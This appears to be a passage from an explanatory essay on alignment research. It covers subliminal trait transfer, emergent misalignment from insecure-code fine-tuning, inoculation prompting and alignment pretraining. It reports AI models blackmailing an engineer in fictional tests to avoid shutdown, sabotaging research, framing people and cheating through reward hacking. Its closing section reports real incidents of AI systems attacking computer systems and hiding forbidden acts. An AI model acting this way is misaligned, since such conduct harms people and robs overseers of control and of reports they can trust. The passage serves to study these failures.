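Subliminal learning is fragile, at least in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it when they trained a small add-on to the network, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained all of the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the numbers. In one test, a model that originally named the wolf 8.9% of the time did so 50.4% of the time after training when given the same opening instruction as in training, and 12.9% of the time when given none. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how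 its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

The student doesn't always get the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the one matching the teacher's trait.

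### Why the numbers say little about human demonstrators

It would be easy to conclude that a clone can absorb a doctor's fear from records that contain no sign of it. A short calculation, a simplified version of a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved, shows why that doesn't follow. Let the student start with parameters θ₀, and let the teacher be the same network after a small change Δ. If J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

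ηJᵀJΔ.

The component of this step in the direction of Δ is proportional to

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any outputs at all, including numbers, therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher to a first approximation, and usually moves it closer.

The argument needs a Δ, a small change that turns the clone's network into the demonstrator's. A doctor isn't a slightly altered copy of the clone's network, so no direction in the clone's parameters corresponds to adding this doctor's fear. The clone can learn about the fear only from patterns that are meaningful outside one particular network, such as extra scans or defensive notes. The warning applies more directly when the demonstrator is another AI model, which is now common because developers train models on each other's output. A shared base isn't always necessary for transfer between models.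 Draganov and colleagues reported transfer between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects, according to Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*.

Hu and colleagues also proved something that seems to contradict the earlier results on inferring motives from behaviour. If a known model generated the data under a hidden instruction s*, an observer can score any candidate instruction s by how badly the model predicts the data with s in place. On average, that score is

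constant + E[D(p(·|x, s*) ‖ p(·|x, s))],

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two sets of predictions match. Under mild conditions, only the true instruction gives the lowest score. In practice, their search method recovered instructions that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, using nothing but lists of numbers.

The contradiction disappears because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't know the planner that turns a person's motives into actions. Here the planner is the network, which the observer has, and only the instruction is missing. Nobody has a working copy of a doctor on which to test different fears until the scan orders match.

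Hu and colleagues also recovered the trait from some datasets whose students had not adopted it. So a motive can be present in the data, and detectable by a good enough method, even when ordinary training doesn't pass it on. Changing the training method can also reduce how much of a trait is passed on. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalised students for drifting from the original model early in training. When the training data consisted of numbers, this cut the average rise in the trait's probability from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. When the data consisted of worked solutions to maths problems, the rise fell from 3.32 points to 0.85, and the students kept nearly all of their improvement at maths.

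### What imitating outputs leaves behind

Although subliminal learning passes on more than the visible content of the outputs, imitation under other conditions does not copy everything the demonstrator has. The evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to stop showing dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge often remains in the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

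Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tried an idealised form of unlearning. They took a model with unwanted knowledge and trained it to imitate a model that had never had it. It imitated that model well, but a little further training brought the knowledge back. They then trained a new, randomly initialised network on the outputs of a model that had been through unlearning. The new network learned the behaviour without the knowledge still hidden in the old one, and that knowledge was much harder to bring back.

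The student's starting point explains much of the difference from subliminal learning. In the number experiments, the student began as a copy of the teacher's base model, which could already be shifted towards a preference for owls. The student in the unlearning experiment was a new network with no suppressed abilities to recover, so it could learn only what it needed to reproduce the outputs.

A motive that never affected the records should behave like the buried ability. If a doctor secretly longs to leave medicine but the longing never changes an order or a sentence in a note, a clone trained from scratch on those records has no reason to acquire it. But the idealised unlearning experiment suggests that an assistant may differ, because its language model learned about spite in pretraining and may keep the capacity for it while imitating someone who has none. Later training might then bring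 it out again.

### Insecure code and an innocent reason

In the most widely discussed of these experiments, the training data contained only conduct that suggested a motive. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaw. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

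They then changed only the reason for the code. In a second dataset, the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code, but users had asked for it so they could teach a class on security. Training on this dataset did not produce the broad misalignment.

An invented calculation shows how an inferred motive could account for both results. Suppose 1% of the programmers a model can imitate are malicious. A malicious programmer slips in an unrequested flaw 80% of the time and anyone else 1% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is

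0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 45%.

If the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the probability stays at 1%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also found some support for the inference inside the network, where features associated with malicious characters control the effect.

Inoculation prompting applies this idea when developers have to train on data that shows an unwanted trait. They add an instruction that asks for the trait during training, then remove it when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every training reply is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training instruction says that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the finished model writes in capitals but answers in English. *Natural Emergent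 Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned elsewhere. Telling them during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though they still cheated on almost every task.

The same actions therefore lead to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on the explanation that comes with them. We would expect this if the model were inferring a motive, but the instruction could also work as a switch. A model might learn to misbehave only when the instruction is present, much as Nief and colleagues' model showed a preference for wolves mainly when it was given the opening instruction from its training. Training with an irrelevant instruction of similar length could help distinguish these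 explanations, because that instruction could serve as a switch but wouldn't explain the conduct. If it prevented misbehaviour elsewhere just as well, there would be no need to suppose that the model had inferred a motive.

### Changing how AIs appear in the training text

Fine-tuning adds a small amount of unusual data at the end of training, so evidence from it doesn't settle where an assistant's ordinary motives come from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on collections of text with different amounts of material about AIs behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AIs made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

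The dispute over self-preservation lacks a decisive test, and this experiment comes close to one because the experimenters controlled the depictions instead of guessing at their influence. But it used depictions of AIs, so it supports the idea that models learn to behave like AIs in fiction more directly than the idea that they inherit a human fear of death. That distinction may matter less than it seems, because in preliminary tests Cocola and colleagues found that stories about AIs influenced the assistant no more than stories about people did, within the accuracy of the experiment.

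*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a related study from Anthropic, examines why the previous generation of Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Misconduct rose in a version of the tests where the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that where safety training had left gaps, the model continued the story as science fiction would, with an AI that turns on its makers. Training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

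The stories described the AI's inner life as well as its actions, including how it set boundaries or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether this mattered. Any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

### Training on reasons

In another experiment, which compares actions with reasons more directly, the same researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and measured how often it did so. They then trained the model on different sets of examples.

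| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resisting them and discussing its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with values | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row's experiment, each of about 10,000 training examples showed an assistant declining a temptation very similar to those in the tests, but misconduct fell by only a third. Examples with the same outward conduct reduced misconduct much more when the assistant also explained its choice.

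The last row is the best evidence that something general carried over. In its training examples, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests the assistant has to act. By contrast, developers trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training.

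"Reasons" here means the explanation in the reply, because the training examples contained no private reasoning. Other differences may also have contributed. Misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles, and that rewriting can improve more than the stated reasons.

A variation described in a note on the method bears on inoculation. Before some well-behaved replies, the researchers inserted an instruction telling the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Training on these examples lowered misconduct more than training without the instruction did. If instructions only triggered the behavior trained alongside them, the good conduct should have faded once the instruction was removed. The result fits better with an inference about character, since behaving well despite contrary instructions is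 stronger evidence of good motives than behaving well without them.

Recording a demonstrator's reasons helps fill the gaps in their records only if those are the reasons they acted on. A doctor who orders a scan out of fear of a lawsuit will probably write "rule out haemorrhage" in the file. A clone trained on such notes would learn both the medical justification and a scan rate that the justification doesn't explain. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the conduct and the reasons together, which nobody can do with records of real people.

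They also found that the trained model gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what it believed itself, which suggests that it had not fully taken on the character. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating, but the improvements lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning aimed at making models harmless.

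Anthropic's more recent assessment is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. A model's explanations are also becoming a less reliable check on its motives. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model that had learned to give admirable reasons without acting on them would be harder to catch.
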